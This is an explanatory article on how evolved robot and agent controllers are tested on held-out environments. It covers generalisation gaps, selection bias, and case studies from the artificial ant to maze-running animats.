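# Testing evolved controllers on held-out environments

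## What a held-out test of an evolved controller measures

A controller is the program or neural network that turns an agent's sensor readings into movements. An engineer can write one by hand, or an evolutionary algorithm can search for one by scoring many candidates on a task, keeping the better ones, varying them at random and repeating. The review *Evolutionary robotics* describes the resulting field as a holistic approach to robot design based on variation and selection.

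An evolutionary run selects controllers by their scores in particular environments, each a concrete instance of a task, such as one maze with its start and goal. A controller that scores well in that maze may be able to navigate mazes in general, or it may only be able to navigate that one. A held-out test runs the controller in environments that played no part in selecting it or in choosing which controller to report, so it gives evidence about whether the controller's ability extends beyond the environments used in the run.

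Researchers have often not tested evolved controllers on held-out environments. In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2011), Pinville, Koos and colleagues tabulated twelve papers published between 1995 and 2011. Six scored controllers in a single environment, none used more than ten environments, and four did not test controllers in new ones. In 2020, *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counter-propagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation* still described generalisation as rarely considered in the field.

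### How an evolutionary run works

A run begins with a population of genomes, each a list of numbers that is usually random at first. A fixed procedure turns each list into a controller, for example by using the numbers as the connection weights of a neural network. Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen write such a network as a function y = F(x, W) in *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter of their textbook *Neuroevolution* (2025). Here x is the sensor readings, y the motor commands, and W the vector of all the network's weights. In the simplest runs, evolution changes W but not the network's shape.

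Each controller then gets a trial. It starts at a given place in the environment, then repeatedly reads its sensors and moves until the task ends or time runs out. The experimenter chooses a formula that turns the trial into one number, the fitness. *The Basics*, the preceding chapter of the same book, gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a ball and whose fitness depends on how close it got.

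The algorithm then selects parents. One common scheme keeps the top fraction of the population, and another picks small groups at random and keeps the best of each. Crossover mixes the numbers of two parents into a child's genome, and mutation adds small random changes. The children form the next generation, which goes through the same trials. The loop stops after a set number of generations or once a controller's fitness is high enough.

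The algorithm does not need to calculate how each weight affected the score (the gradient), so it can be used on tasks where the experimenter can observe only the final outcome. However, it selects controllers by fitness alone. Two controllers with equal fitness are equally likely to reproduce, even if they achieved that fitness in different ways.

### A maze with ten junctions

An example is a maze with ten two-way junctions between the start and the goal. A wrong turn leads to a dead end and finishes the trial. A lamp hangs on the correct side of each junction, and the agent has a light sensor on each side. The maze is deterministic, so with the same start and walls, the same movements always lead to the same place.

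One controller turns towards the lamp at every junction, while another ignores the lamps and plays back a fixed list of turns. The second has a memorised route, a sequence of movements that succeeds in one environment without depending usefully on the sensors. Both reach the goal every time, so both have perfect fitness, and repeating the trial would not distinguish them.

Testing in a new maze can distinguish a controller that follows the lamps from one that replays a fixed list of turns. Suppose a generator, the procedure that produces random environments of one kind, tosses a fair coin at each of ten junctions to decide which side is correct. The lamp-follower solves every maze the generator produces. The fixed list is right at any one junction with probability 1/2, and at all ten with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

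Evolution can easily find such a list. Suppose fitness is the number of junctions an agent passes before its first mistake, and each trial flips one randomly chosen turn, keeping the change only if the agent gets further. On average, a random starting list has five wrong turns and each takes ten flips to correct, so the run reaches a perfect score after about fifty trials. The agent uses no sensor readings at any point.

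The same thing has happened outside mazes. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) discusses a widely used set of Atari video games, almost all of which are deterministic and start from the same state every time. Some agents reached state-of-the-art scores on these games by replaying a memorised sequence of actions and ignoring the state of the game.

A single list of turns no longer works once a second training maze is added, unless the two mazes share all ten turns. A controller could still store two lists and choose between them using an early cue, such as the length of the first corridor. With n mazes it needs n lists and cues to tell the mazes apart, while the lamp rule stays the same size. At some point the general rule should become easier to evolve than the lists. That point depends on the network, the sensors and the task, and experimenters have had to look for it case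 by case.

### Three sets of environments and the gap between them

The usual remedy, which comes from supervised machine learning, is to divide the environments into three sets. Pinville and colleagues formalised this approach for robots. Scores in the training environments influence selection. Researchers use the validation environments during the run to estimate how well controllers generalise, and use that estimate to steer the run or stop it. They use the held-out environments only after they have made every choice.

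If F(x, ω) is the fitness of controller x in environment ω, its average score over a set Ω of environments is

$$\bar{F}(x,\Omega)=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}F(x,\omega)$$

where |Ω| is the number of environments in the set. The generalisation gap is the average in training minus the average in the held-out set:

$$\text{gap}(x)=\bar{F}(x,\Omega_{\text{train}})-\bar{F}(x,\Omega_{\text{test}})$$

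In some designs, the experimenter draws a few environments from a large pool each generation, then tests the best controller on the whole pool. Pinville and colleagues object that any environment in that final test may already have influenced selection, so the result is a poor estimate of performance in new environments.

In a same-generator test, the held-out environments are new ones from the generator that produced the training environments. In a shifted test, they differ systematically from the training environments, for example by being larger. The table gives the share of trials in which each of five hypothetical controllers reaches the goal in the ten-junction training maze, in new mazes from the same generator, and in mazes with twenty junctions.

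| Controller | Training maze | New mazes, ten junctions | New mazes, twenty junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays back a list of ten turns | 100% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Follows the lamps | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the lamps, halts after ten turns | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows the lamps, misreads one in ten | 35% | 35% | 12% |
| Turns at random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

On the same-generator test, only the fixed list has a gap between its training and held-out scores, and that gap is 99.9 points. The controller that turns at random has a gap of zero but is useless. The one that misreads a tenth of the lamps also has a gap of zero, but it fails in two out of three mazes in every set. A small gap means that the training score predicted the held-out score well, but both scores may be low.

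Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about agents that learn from reward, and recommend reporting the gap only as a supplement to test performance. They note that a user moving to a new setting may prefer a method with a lower test score if its gap is much smaller, because its performance is less likely to fall below its training level. They also caution, particularly for shifted tests, that when the test environments are easier or harder than the training ones, the gap mixes the difference in difficulty with a failure to generalise.

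The gap also depends on how the experimenter defines fitness. If fitness is the fraction of junctions an agent passes before its first mistake, the fixed list scores about 10% in a new maze, and its gap shrinks from 99.9 points to 90 with no change in behaviour.

A gap between training and held-out scores often appears only over the course of training. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent was trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in one fixed environment. Its scores improved steadily there but stayed low in unseen environments, so the run would have looked successful from the training curve alone.

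### Small disturbances and different layouts

Many robot experiments use a narrower test than either column of new mazes. They add noise to the sensors or start the robot a few centimetres from its usual place. Pinville and colleagues call the ability to cope with such changes robustness, and treat it as a special case of generalisation, limited to small variations. Generalisation in their broader sense also covers large changes, such as an arena twice the size or a completely different starting position.

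A controller can be robust without being general. Suppose it uses distance sensors to stay in the middle of a corridor and detect junctions, but takes its turns from a stored list. It recovers when nudged sideways and still reaches the goal when noise is added to its motors. In a maze with different turns, it does no better than an agent that replays motor commands without sensing, because its stored turns fit only one layout. Noise is therefore a good test for agents that replay raw motor commands, but it is unlikely to reveal that this controller depends on a single layout.

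### Luck in the winning score

A training score can mislead even when no controller has memorised anything. Suppose 200 controllers each solve exactly half of all possible mazes, with each controller's half independent of the others', and the run tests each one on ten random mazes. Most will solve four, five or six, but the best will solve about nine on average. That controller is no better than the others and will solve about half of any fresh mazes. This is selection bias, in which the best of many noisy scores overestimates the ability of the controller that achieved it. With a hundred mazes each, the best score would be about 64%, and the overestimate would fall from about 41 percentage points to 14.

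Statisticians and machine-learning researchers know the effect well. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that a criterion for choosing between models needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be unbiased, because selection can over-fit to a noisy criterion. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better, a loop similar to an evolutionary run. The loop's final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when it judged rewrites on 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

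This bias affects evolved controllers whenever their environments vary. Pagliuca and Nolfi (2019) write in *Robust optimization through neuroevolution* that the controller with the highest fitness in a run has typically met favourable conditions and does much worse in others. They recommend testing every controller in a generation under the same set of conditions, so that none wins because its conditions were easier. They also test the best controller of each generation under a further series of new conditions and use the results to pick the final winner. This is a sound way to choose a controller, but the further series is a validation set under the definitions above, because the experimenter uses it to decide which controller to report. The winner's score in that series is again the best of many, so an unbiased estimate of its performance requires another set of environments that nobody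 has used for choosing.

Averaging fitness over more trials reduces the role of luck in selection. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a book chapter, describes a simulated two-legged walker on randomly generated terrain, where a weak controller can survive selection because its terrain was easy. The task counts as solved when a controller averages above 300 points over 100 random terrains. The best controller averaged 220 to 230 when fitness came from single trials. When fitness was averaged over 16 random terrains, the final controller passed 300, but each evaluation took sixteen times as much computation. The improvement probably came both from fewer selection mistakes and from each controller having to cope with more kinds of terrain, but this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

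### Where the experiments differ

Evaluating each controller in more training environments makes memorising them harder and scores less noisy, but a fixed amount of computing then allows fewer generations. A population of 200 tried in ten mazes, for example, needs 2,000 trials per generation.

Another decision is how often to rotate the training environments, meaning replace them during a run. Rotation can happen every generation or, say, every hundred. A controller that has memorised the current mazes loses its advantage at the next replacement, but frequent replacement also makes fitness fluctuate for reasons unrelated to ability, which weakens selection. The best interval isn't obvious. Pagliuca and Nolfi cite earlier experiments in which changing the conditions every generation beat never changing them, and changing them every 20 or 50 generations sometimes did better still.

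The result also depends on how much the test environment differs from the training environments. The 2020 study of counter-propagation neuro-controllers evolved its controllers in one maze and tested them in a dramatically different one, where ordinary feed-forward networks failed. Such a failure is hard to interpret without another test in a maze more like the training one. For example, the fixed list and the lamp-follower that halts after ten turns both score zero in the twenty-junction maze, and only a test in new ten-junction mazes shows that the lamp-follower had learned to use the lamps.

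## Early runs that memorised a single trail or a fixed order of trials

### The artificial ant

The ten-junction maze was a made-up example, but real runs with the artificial ant also adapted controllers to one layout. The ant is a simulated creature that has to follow a broken trail across a grid. Jefferson, Collins and colleagues used it in *The Genesys System* (1991) to test whether evolution could produce programs with complex behaviour.

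Their ant stands on one square of a 32 by 32 grid whose edges wrap around. It faces north, south, east or west, and its only sensor is a single bit that indicates whether the square directly ahead belongs to the trail. At each step it can move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trail, which they named the John Muir trail, has 89 squares, and fitness is the number of trail squares the ant reaches in 200 steps. The trail begins with three right turns and a left turn. From the 42nd square some corners are missing, at the 58th there is a gap of two squares, and the last stretch consists of separate squares a knight's move apart.

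Most of the controllers they describe are finite state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, here at most 32. A table gives the action and next state for each combination of current state and sensor reading, and evolution changes the table.

Jefferson and colleagues also built an ant by hand, with five states. If it senses trail ahead, it moves forward. Otherwise it turns right and looks again, and after four right turns it is back in its original direction and steps forward anyway. This strategy should work on any trail where walking straight and looking around is enough to find the next square, but it is slow. A missing square on a straight stretch takes five steps to cross, a right turn adds one step, and a left turn adds three. The hand-built ant needs 314 steps for the whole trail and has reached only 81 squares when its 200 steps run out.

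To score more than 81, an ant therefore has to save time, and it can do so with shortcuts that fit this one trail. The hand-built ant takes ten steps to cross the two-square gap, but an ant that walks straight across without looking takes two. The direction of search also matters. The hand-built ant takes six extra steps on the first four turns because three of them go right, and it would take ten on a mirror image of the trail.

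Jefferson and colleagues named the best ant of one run Joyner. It appeared after 200 generations with a population of 65,536, has 13 states, and reaches all 89 squares in exactly 200 steps, the most it was allowed. The same sequence of three states takes it across two double gaps, round a left turn with a missing corner, and over a knight's jump. Jefferson and colleagues describe the logic as "exquisitely adapted" to this trail, and suggest that evolution had compiled knowledge of the environment into the ant's structure. They ran their ants only on the John Muir trail, so Joyner has no held-out score, but it would miss the perfect score on any trail where it needed even one more step.

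Joyner must use its sensor to keep its place on the trail, so it has not memorised a route in the strict sense. A 13-state machine that ignored its sensor would start repeating itself within 13 steps, and the trail is far too irregular for that to work. But Joyner has evolved responses for when the trail disappears, and the right response depends on where this trail's gaps and corners are. It resembles the corridor-following robot with stored turns in this respect.

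Jefferson and colleagues warned readers that the task "does not require general trail following ability" and that nobody should be surprised to see ants fitted to the trail's quirks. They aimed to show that evolution could produce programs at all.

John Koza's book *Genetic Programming* (1992) made the ant a standard problem, using a different trail called the Santa Fe trail. It has 89 pieces of food on a 32 by 32 grid, again with gaps and missing corners. Genetic programming evolves programs, usually trees of instructions. Koza's ant can only check for food in the square ahead, move forward, turn left or turn right. It repeats its program until time runs out.

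These programs have no variables, but a fixed sequence of actions can store information instead. If every missing corner on a trail bends left, a program can step into the gap and turn left without checking the right. On a trail with a right-hand bend, the same program leads the ant away from the food. The sensor reading at the gap is identical in both cases, so only the training trail determines which response evolution favours.

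The usual fitness measure also counts food eaten in any order, so an ant can gain by leaving the trail and rejoining it elsewhere. William Langdon, a genetic programming researcher, redefined the task so that the ant had to follow the trail in roughly the right order. A simple genetic programming system then performed about three times better. This improvement was on a single trail, so it doesn't show whether the resulting ants could follow another.

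### Training trails and test trails

In *Evolving a generalised behaviour* (1998), Ibrahim Kuscu set out to show that a solution to the ant problem is very unlikely to be general, because it relies on particular features of the Santa Fe trail. Kuscu proposed separating training from testing, as machine learning does. A second paper that year also reported that evolved ants were brittle, meaning they failed when conditions changed.

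In a 1999 doctoral thesis, Kuscu discussed the ant problem as part of a wider criticism of genetic programming. Kuscu argued that evolutionary methods tend to memorise, like a look-up table, rather than generalise. One experiment in the thesis suggested that learned behaviours could generalise if the training used a sample of environments.

When ants are trained on several trails, fitness is an average over the trails, so a shortcut that gains four squares on one trail and loses ten on another lowers the score. An ant could store separate shortcuts for each trail, like the lists of turns in the maze example, but a one-bit sensor makes trails hard to tell apart, and Jefferson's machines, with at most 32 states, would soon have run out of states.

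Training on a sample of trails does not remove shortcuts that work on all of them. If every training trail has only left-hand missing corners, an ant that always turns left at a missing corner is not penalised. Test trails from the same generator would not reveal the problem, because they would have the same corners. A shifted test, with right-hand missing corners, would be needed to show that the ant had learned a regularity of the generator.

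Kuscu, by then publishing as Kushchu, returned to the subject in two journal articles in 2002. In *Evolution at Learning*, Kushchu (2003) assessed several evolutionary experiments by the standards of machine learning and still had to argue that generalisation deserved more attention.

### Test cases that resemble the training cases

Separating training from test environments is useful only if the two differ enough. An experiment with groups of simulated robots shows how easily they can be too similar. Iba (1998), in *Evolutionary learning of communicating agents*, used genetic programming to evolve programs for four agents that had to go through a narrow passage to reach their separate goals. Agents travelling in opposite directions tended to block each other. Iba wanted to know whether agents that could send each other messages would do better than agents that could not.

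Iba designed six training scenarios and three test scenarios, then rotated them or widened their passages to make 24 training cases and 9 test cases. Fitness was the average over the training cases. Over ten runs, the communicating agents took about 60 generations on average to solve the task, while the other agents had not solved it after 100. The communicating agents also did better on the test cases.

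However, Iba notes that two of the test cases are one training case rotated by 90 and 180 degrees. The agents' main inputs are arrows pointing to their goals and to their neighbours, and these arrows rotate with the map. A program built from these inputs should behave almost identically in all three cases, so success in the rotated cases is weak evidence that it would work on new layouts.

Iba attributes the silent agents' failure to memorisation, saying they adapted to particular situations and could not handle several at once. But the silent agents also did badly on the training cases, and in one of them only a single agent reached its goal. Memorisation would normally produce much higher scores in training than on held-out cases. The results fit equally well with another explanation, which the low scores on both sets suggest: without messages, the agents had no means to coordinate in a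 narrow passage.

Iba's second task was a better test. Four agents had to surround a moving prey on a grid, with 15 randomly generated maps for training and 10 for testing. For the experiment on communication, Iba reports the average number of maps the best programs solved. The percentages below assume that this experiment used the same 15 training and 10 test maps as the previous one.

| Agents | Training maps solved | Test maps solved |
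|---|---|---|
| No communication | 2.71 (18%) | 1.71 (17%) |
| Communication | 4.83 (32%) | 3.17 (32%) |
| Communication, plus a check on whether the prey is visible | 5.00 (33%) | 3.50 (35%) |

As percentages, the training and test scores are nearly equal. Every group's raw count is lower on the test maps because there were fewer of them. The programs generalised well from one random map to another, but they did not do very well on either set. Iba attributes the fluctuations in the best fitness to the randomness of the maps, which suggests that each generation faced new ones. That would have left little opportunity to memorise any particular map.

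### One test case, changed during the run

In *Minimising Testing in Genetic Programming* (2011), Langdon found that genetic programming could avoid over-fitting and evolve general solutions with as little as "one dynamic training case". This is a counterexample to the idea, which the ant experiments might suggest, that a general program needs many training environments in each generation. The conference version of the paper, *Generalisation in genetic programming* (2011), is more cautious and says that one test may be enough.

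"Dynamic" here means that the case changes during the run. If a program were always scored on the same case, and the answer was 1, it could get full marks by always answering 1. Langdon's result therefore shows that the variety can come over time instead of all within one generation, but not that a single fixed environment is enough.

The tasks were multiplexer logic functions with 11, 20 or 37 inputs. In the 11-input version, three inputs form an address, the other eight hold data, and the correct output is the data bit at that address. This version has 2^11, or 2,048, possible input combinations, and the 37-input version has about 137 billion. A general solution is right on all of them.

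A single test case could be enough if it changes every generation. Suppose selection removed every program that got the current case wrong. A program that always answers 1 is right half the time, so its chance of surviving 20 random cases would be about one in a million. A program that is right on 90% of inputs would have a 12% chance, and a fully general one would always survive. Real selection is less strict, and programs change as they reproduce, but a line of descent is still tested on many cases over the generations, even though each program faces only one.

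The task helps in two further ways. Inputs to a multiplexer share the same logic, so a piece of program that picks out the right data bit for one address works for all 256 inputs with that address, and a single case is evidence about many others. Multiplexer programs also have no earlier steps to keep track of, because a program takes one set of inputs and returns one bit. It therefore can't adapt to a fixed order of events, as an ant can with the gaps and corners of its trail.

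Selection based on only a few random cases is very noisy. If a program that always answers 1 is improved to handle one address correctly, it gets 128 more of the 2,048 inputs right, so a single random case would reveal the improvement only one time in sixteen. Such selection works best where each test takes little computation and the population is large. In a robot maze, where success can depend on dozens of decisions in a row, a single changing case might give much less useful information.

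### Networks that could learn in only one order

Changing the training conditions in every generation is an older idea than most of this work. Jonathan Baxter described it in 1992 in *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks*, which appeared in the volume *Complex Systems*. The online copy is dated December 2025, when it was posted, but the paper comes from the same period as the early ant experiments.

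Baxter's networks had to learn rather than navigate, and their "environment" was the way the experiment taught them. Each network had one input and one output, each either +1 or −1, so there were four possible functions: always −1, always +1, copy the input, and reverse it. A good network could be taught any of the four.

To teach a function, the experiment fixed the input and output at a correct pair of values, let the rest of the network update several times, and then did the same with the other pair. To test the network, it fixed only the input and checked whether the output settled on the right value. The connections had strengths of +1 or −1, and some could change during teaching, following a rule that used only the values of the two nodes they joined. Evolution determined which nodes had connections, which connections could change, and the rule itself.

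With N the number of errors out of a possible 32, fitness was

$$\text{fitness}=\frac{1}{1+N}$$

In the first experiments, Baxter kept the order of the functions, the order of the training pairs and the number of updates fixed throughout the run. The resulting networks could learn under those conditions, but failed to learn if any of them changed even slightly.

A network can come to depend on the timing of the experiment, much as Joyner depended on the positions of the gaps. For example, its output might alternate between right and wrong at every update. If the experiment always reads the output after an even number of updates, the network always looks right. One more update would give the wrong answer, but the run never tests this.

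Baxter then tested every network several times per generation, each time in a randomly generated environment. The environments varied in the order of the functions, the order of the training pairs and the number of updates, which ranged from four to eight. Baxter tried between two and six tests per generation, and five was the smallest number that consistently produced networks with a general ability to learn.

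To measure that ability, Baxter retested the best network of each generation under every combination of conditions. The conditions were 24 orders of the four functions, two orders of the training pairs, two orders of the test pairs and five numbers of updates. Each combination had 16 random starting states, for a total of 7,680 environments. Four of the five runs produced a network that was perfect in all of them, the fastest after 35 generations. Baxter gave up on the fifth run after 200 generations.

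This retest is not a held-out test, because it includes conditions that had already influenced selection. That matters less here than it would for mazes, because Baxter tried all 480 combinations of orders and updates, so only the starting states were left to sample.

Baxter also worked out how one successful network functioned, which few evolutionary experiments have done. Its five nodes and two changeable connections allow 128 states. For either input, the network always settles into one of four stable states and never cycles. Each of the four functions corresponds to a pair of these stable states, one for each input, and teaching moves the network into the right pair. Once the network has settled, a few extra updates don't change its state. This is direct evidence of a general mechanism and explains why the network no longer depends on timing.

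In the typical run that Baxter plots, the best network reached perfect fitness several generations before any network did well across all environments. Selection bias is one likely reason. In a population of 8,192, about 256 networks would pass five random tests even if every network worked in exactly half of all conditions. The fitness formula also exaggerates the shortfall, because a single error out of 32 halves the score.

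### Why the random environments worked

Baxter anticipated an obvious objection: why didn't evolution just produce networks fitted to five environments instead of one? The paper gives two reasons.

The first is that the environments changed. A network might fit the five conditions of its own generation, but its offspring would face five others, where the adaptation would no longer help. Over many generations, genes that helped in most conditions would replace genes that helped only in particular ones.

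Baxter's numbers make this plausible. Five tests cover about 1% of the 480 combinations, so a network that worked only in those five would almost certainly fail in the next generation. Nearly general networks are harder to remove. One that works in 90% of conditions passes five random tests 59% of the time, but has only about a 0.5% chance of passing for ten generations in a row. With two tests per generation, that chance rises to 12%.

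The second reason, Baxter argues, is that at some point a strategy that works everywhere becomes easier to find than one that works only in a particular set of conditions. For these networks, learning in five environments seemed about as hard as learning in all of them. The same argument applied to the lamp rule in the maze.

Baxter's experiment cannot separate the two reasons, because the second design both used more environments and replaced them every generation. Separating them would require a run with five environments that never change. That run would produce general networks if the second reason were sufficient, but networks fitted to those five environments if the first reason were the main one.

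The environments also changed every generation in the runs with fewer tests, yet two, three or four tests did not reliably work. So replacing the environments was not enough on its own, at least at this population size and run length. This fits Baxter's second reason, since two environments may be easier to fit than all of them. But it also fits the simpler explanation that scores from two tests are noisier, so selection made more mistakes.

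Langdon's multiplexers are evidence for the first reason on its own. A program that is right on one case is far easier to find than one that is right on all 2,048, so ease of discovery cannot explain why general programs prevailed. Changing the test case must have kept removing programs that were right on only some cases.

The second reason can fail, as it did with the ant. A general strategy was easy to find, since the hand-built ant has only five states and evolution typically matched its score of 81 within 20 generations. But evolution then produced more specialised ants, because the time limit rewarded anything that helped an ant finish this one trail faster. In Baxter's task, a general network already had the maximum fitness, so specialising could not improve it. A general strategy therefore needs to be easy to find and to score at least as well in training as the narrow alternatives.

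Changing the environments can help with that too. An ant that met a new trail every generation would gain little from shortcuts that fitted the previous one, even under a strict time limit. Nick Jakobi later used a related idea for robots, randomly varying the details of a simulator so that controllers could not rely on them. Baxter replaced the conditions in every generation, but a set of maze experiments kept each training maze for 100 generations.

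## Maze-running agents whose training maze was replaced every 100 generations

In the first of these maze experiments, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved simulated agents to get through a maze as fast as possible (*Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*). Each run used one training maze at a time, which was replaced with a new random maze every 100 generations. The researchers also scored the agents in ten mazes that were not used for selection.

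The study's main aim was to test whether integrated information rises as agents become fitter, not to study generalisation. Integrated information measures how far a network processes information as a whole rather than in separate parts. The test needed a score that reflected skill at mazes in general, so the researchers replaced the training maze every 100 generations and kept other mazes aside.

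### The agent and its maze

The maze is a long strip crossed by walls at varying distances. Each wall has one door at a random position. The agent gets 300 time steps to travel as far along the strip as it can. There are at least 26 walls, and an agent that passes the last one starts again at the beginning of the same maze.

The agent always faces along the strip and cannot turn. At each step it can move forward, move left, move right or stay where it is. Twelve bits describe its state:

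| Bits | Function |
|---|---|
| Three front sensors | Detect a wall straight ahead, ahead to the left and ahead to the right |
| Two side sensors | Detect contact with the left or right edge of the maze |
| One door sensor | Reads 1 in a doorway if the next door is to the right, otherwise 0 |
| Four internal bits | Available for memory or intermediate calculations |
| Two motor bits | Select one of the four moves |

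The door sensor gives a signal only while the agent stands in a doorway, but the agent can't use that signal until it reaches the next wall, several steps later. An agent that has not stored the signal must guess which way to go along the wall. If it guesses wrong, it may walk to the edge of the maze before turning back.

The simulation clears all twelve bits at every time step before writing new values, so the controller must keep rewriting even a single bit to store it.

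The controller is a network of small gates. Each gate reads up to four bits and writes up to three, using a table that gives the probability of every output for every input. Evolution determines the tables and the wiring. Edlund and colleagues did not allow any probability to reach zero, so every gate occasionally gives the wrong output. Under their formula, a gate with one output bit can give the intended output at most 256 times in 257. Even in a perfect design, such a gate would be wrong about once in a 300-step trial.

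These details make a memorised route unlikely. After the first misfire, a stored list of moves would no longer match the agent's position in the maze. The agent can also write to only six bits, four internal and two motor. It would have to use their 64 combinations both to steer and to keep track of its place among 26 or more walls. A controller could still adapt to one maze in smaller ways, for example by trying the right-hand side first if most of that maze's doors lie to the right.

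### One score for selection and another for unseen mazes

Edlund and colleagues evolved 64 separate populations of 300 controllers for 50,000 generations each. They replaced the maze every 100 generations, so each population trained on 500 mazes. All the agents in a generation ran the same maze.

The agent's progress at time t, measured in laps, is

$$p_t=L_t+1-\frac{d_t}{D}$$

Here L_t is the number of times the agent has already passed the last doorway, d_t is its shortest distance to that doorway at time t, and D is the largest such distance from anywhere in the maze. The score for one trial adds up this progress over all 300 time steps:

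$$\text{score}=\sum_{t}p_t$$ An agent that moves twice as fast scores about twice as much. A delay at an early wall costs more than the same delay near the end, because it lowers the agent's progress at every later step.

Because the gates are random, the same agent can do well in one trial and badly in the next. Each agent therefore ran the current maze ten times. Dividing each score by the highest attainable in that maze gives ten relative scores, r_1 to r_10, and selection fitness was their geometric mean:

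$$\text{selection fitness}=\sqrt[10]{r_1 r_2\cdots r_{10}}$$

To measure general skill, Edlund and colleagues used what they call control fitness. The agent runs ten unseen mazes ten times each, and control fitness is the ordinary average of the hundred relative scores:

$$\text{control fitness}=\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_{100}}{100}$$

The two kinds of mean treat a bad trial very differently. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 in nine trials and 0.1 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 0.82, but its geometric mean is

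$$(0.9^{9}\times 0.1)^{1/10}\approx 0.72$$

Edlund and colleagues used the geometric mean of trial scores for selection because they wanted reliable agents and considered it a better predictor of whether an agent's descendants would last. A zero in one of ten trials makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are. Selection can therefore favor an agent that scores 0.75 every time over one with a higher arithmetic mean but one very bad trial. They wanted control fitness to track overall performance without dropping sharply after one failure.

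Because of this choice, selection fitness minus control fitness is not quite the generalisation gap defined earlier. Selection fitness uses a geometric mean, which is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same scores, so the agent in the example would have a difference of about minus 10 points even if it behaved identically in training and unseen mazes. When selection fitness is higher than control fitness, some other effect must have more than offset the difference between the two formulas.

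### How the best agent learned to use the door signal

In the run that produced the best agent, navigation improved in stages. At generation 2,000, after about 20 mazes, the agent went forward whenever it was in front of an opening and otherwise wandered at random. It scored 15.8% of the maximum. By generation 14,000, it still chose its initial direction at random, but it could keep moving in that direction along a wall and reverse when it touched the edge, which raised its score to 47.9%. Around generation 15,000, the lineage began to store the door signal, and by generation 49,000 the score had reached 88.2%.

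Edlund and colleagues disabled this last controller's bits and gates one at a time to work out how it operates. Only nine of its 17 gates matter, and it uses a single internal bit for memory.

In a doorway, the controller sets a memory bit to 0 if the door signal is on and to 1 if it is off. The bit feeds back to itself, which preserves its value until the agent reaches the next wall, where the agent goes right if the bit is 0 and left if it is 1. Once the agent is moving, the controller no longer needs the stored signal, because it can read its own motor bit and continue in the same direction. The agent reverses direction when it touches an edge and goes through an opening when one is straight ahead.

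This mechanism does not depend on where the doors are in a particular maze, so, like Baxter's analysis of a network that could learn, it is direct evidence of a general skill.

The best evolved agent from the 64 runs had a control fitness of 88.27% in mazes it had never encountered. A controller that Edlund and colleagues wrote by hand and describe as optimal reached only 93%, because its gates also had to make occasional mistakes. The evolved agent therefore achieved about 95% of that score.

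The 88.27% is biased upward, though probably only slightly, because Edlund and colleagues used the same control scores to pick the best of the 64 runs. They give an uncertainty of 0.78 percentage points. If this is a standard error, luck would raise the best score among 64 equally good agents by less than two points, and it would raise the score less here because the runs differed greatly in real ability.

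Most of that difference came from whether agents used the door signal. The runs fell into two groups, one above 70% and the other below about 60%. No agent could exceed 70% without using the signal, which requires at least one bit of memory. One run used the signal but still stayed below 60%.

Another run reached 74% with a different mechanism. Its memory bit indicates by default that the next door is to the left. A signal for the right flips the bit, which stays flipped until the agent has begun to move right. So the same sequence of selection pressures did not always produce the same controller, even when both controllers stored the same information.

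### Lucky winners and surviving ancestors

Edlund and colleagues took the run that produced the best agent and plotted selection fitness and control fitness together, both for the top scorer in each generation and for the ancestors of the final population.

The top scorer's selection fitness was almost always higher than its control fitness, which Edlund and colleagues attribute to chance. In a population of 300, some agent will guess the right direction at one wall after another and get a high score without being especially good. Its luck does not carry over to the control mazes. This is the selection bias described earlier, here caused by random choices within a single maze.

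The ancestors showed no such pattern. The algorithm used no crossover, so each agent had one parent, and any final agent's ancestry could be traced back along a single line to the first generation. Traced backward, the lines from all 300 final agents merge into one within a fairly small number of generations. Edlund and colleagues therefore treated the agent on this line at generation 49,000 as the run's final result. Along the line, selection fitness scattered above and below control fitness.

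Their explanation is that ancestors are there "for a reason and not by chance", because their genes went on to succeed in later generations. A lucky score might earn an agent a few extra offspring, but those offspring inherit only its controller and are tested in new trials, and in a new maze after at most 100 generations.

As a rough example, suppose all 300 agents would average 60% in the long run, and luck gives their ten-trial scores a standard deviation of five points. The highest score in the generation would be about 74%, an overestimate of 14 points. The algorithm copied the top three agents unchanged and filled the other places by a lottery in which an agent's chance was proportional to its fitness. An agent with 65% therefore had only a slightly better chance than one with 60%. The average score of a parent would be about 60.5%, so the ancestors' scores would contain almost none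 of the 14-point overestimate.

If the whole population had specialised in a maze during its 100 generations there, the ancestors living at that time would have scored above their control scores in that maze, especially just before it changed. Their scores instead scattered around control fitness, so strong specialisation of the whole population seems unlikely.

A minority of agents specialized to one training maze could still have gone unnoticed. They would have been less likely to leave descendants once the maze changed, so the surviving lineage would tend not to include them. Some of the top scorers might have been specialists as well as lucky. Running each top scorer another ten times in the same training maze would separate luck from specialization, because adaptation to the maze would still raise scores in the new trials and earlier luck would not. The published comparison doesn't include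 this test.

The comparison is a good reason to report a somewhat earlier ancestor instead of the top scorer of the last generation. The ancestor's genes have already been tested through many descendants, so no extra evaluations are needed.

### A larger repeat, and what happened without selection

Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They also wanted to study how fitness relates to measures of complexity. They ran 126 evolutionary histories of 60,000 generations each, again with a new maze every 100 generations, so each history used 600 training mazes.

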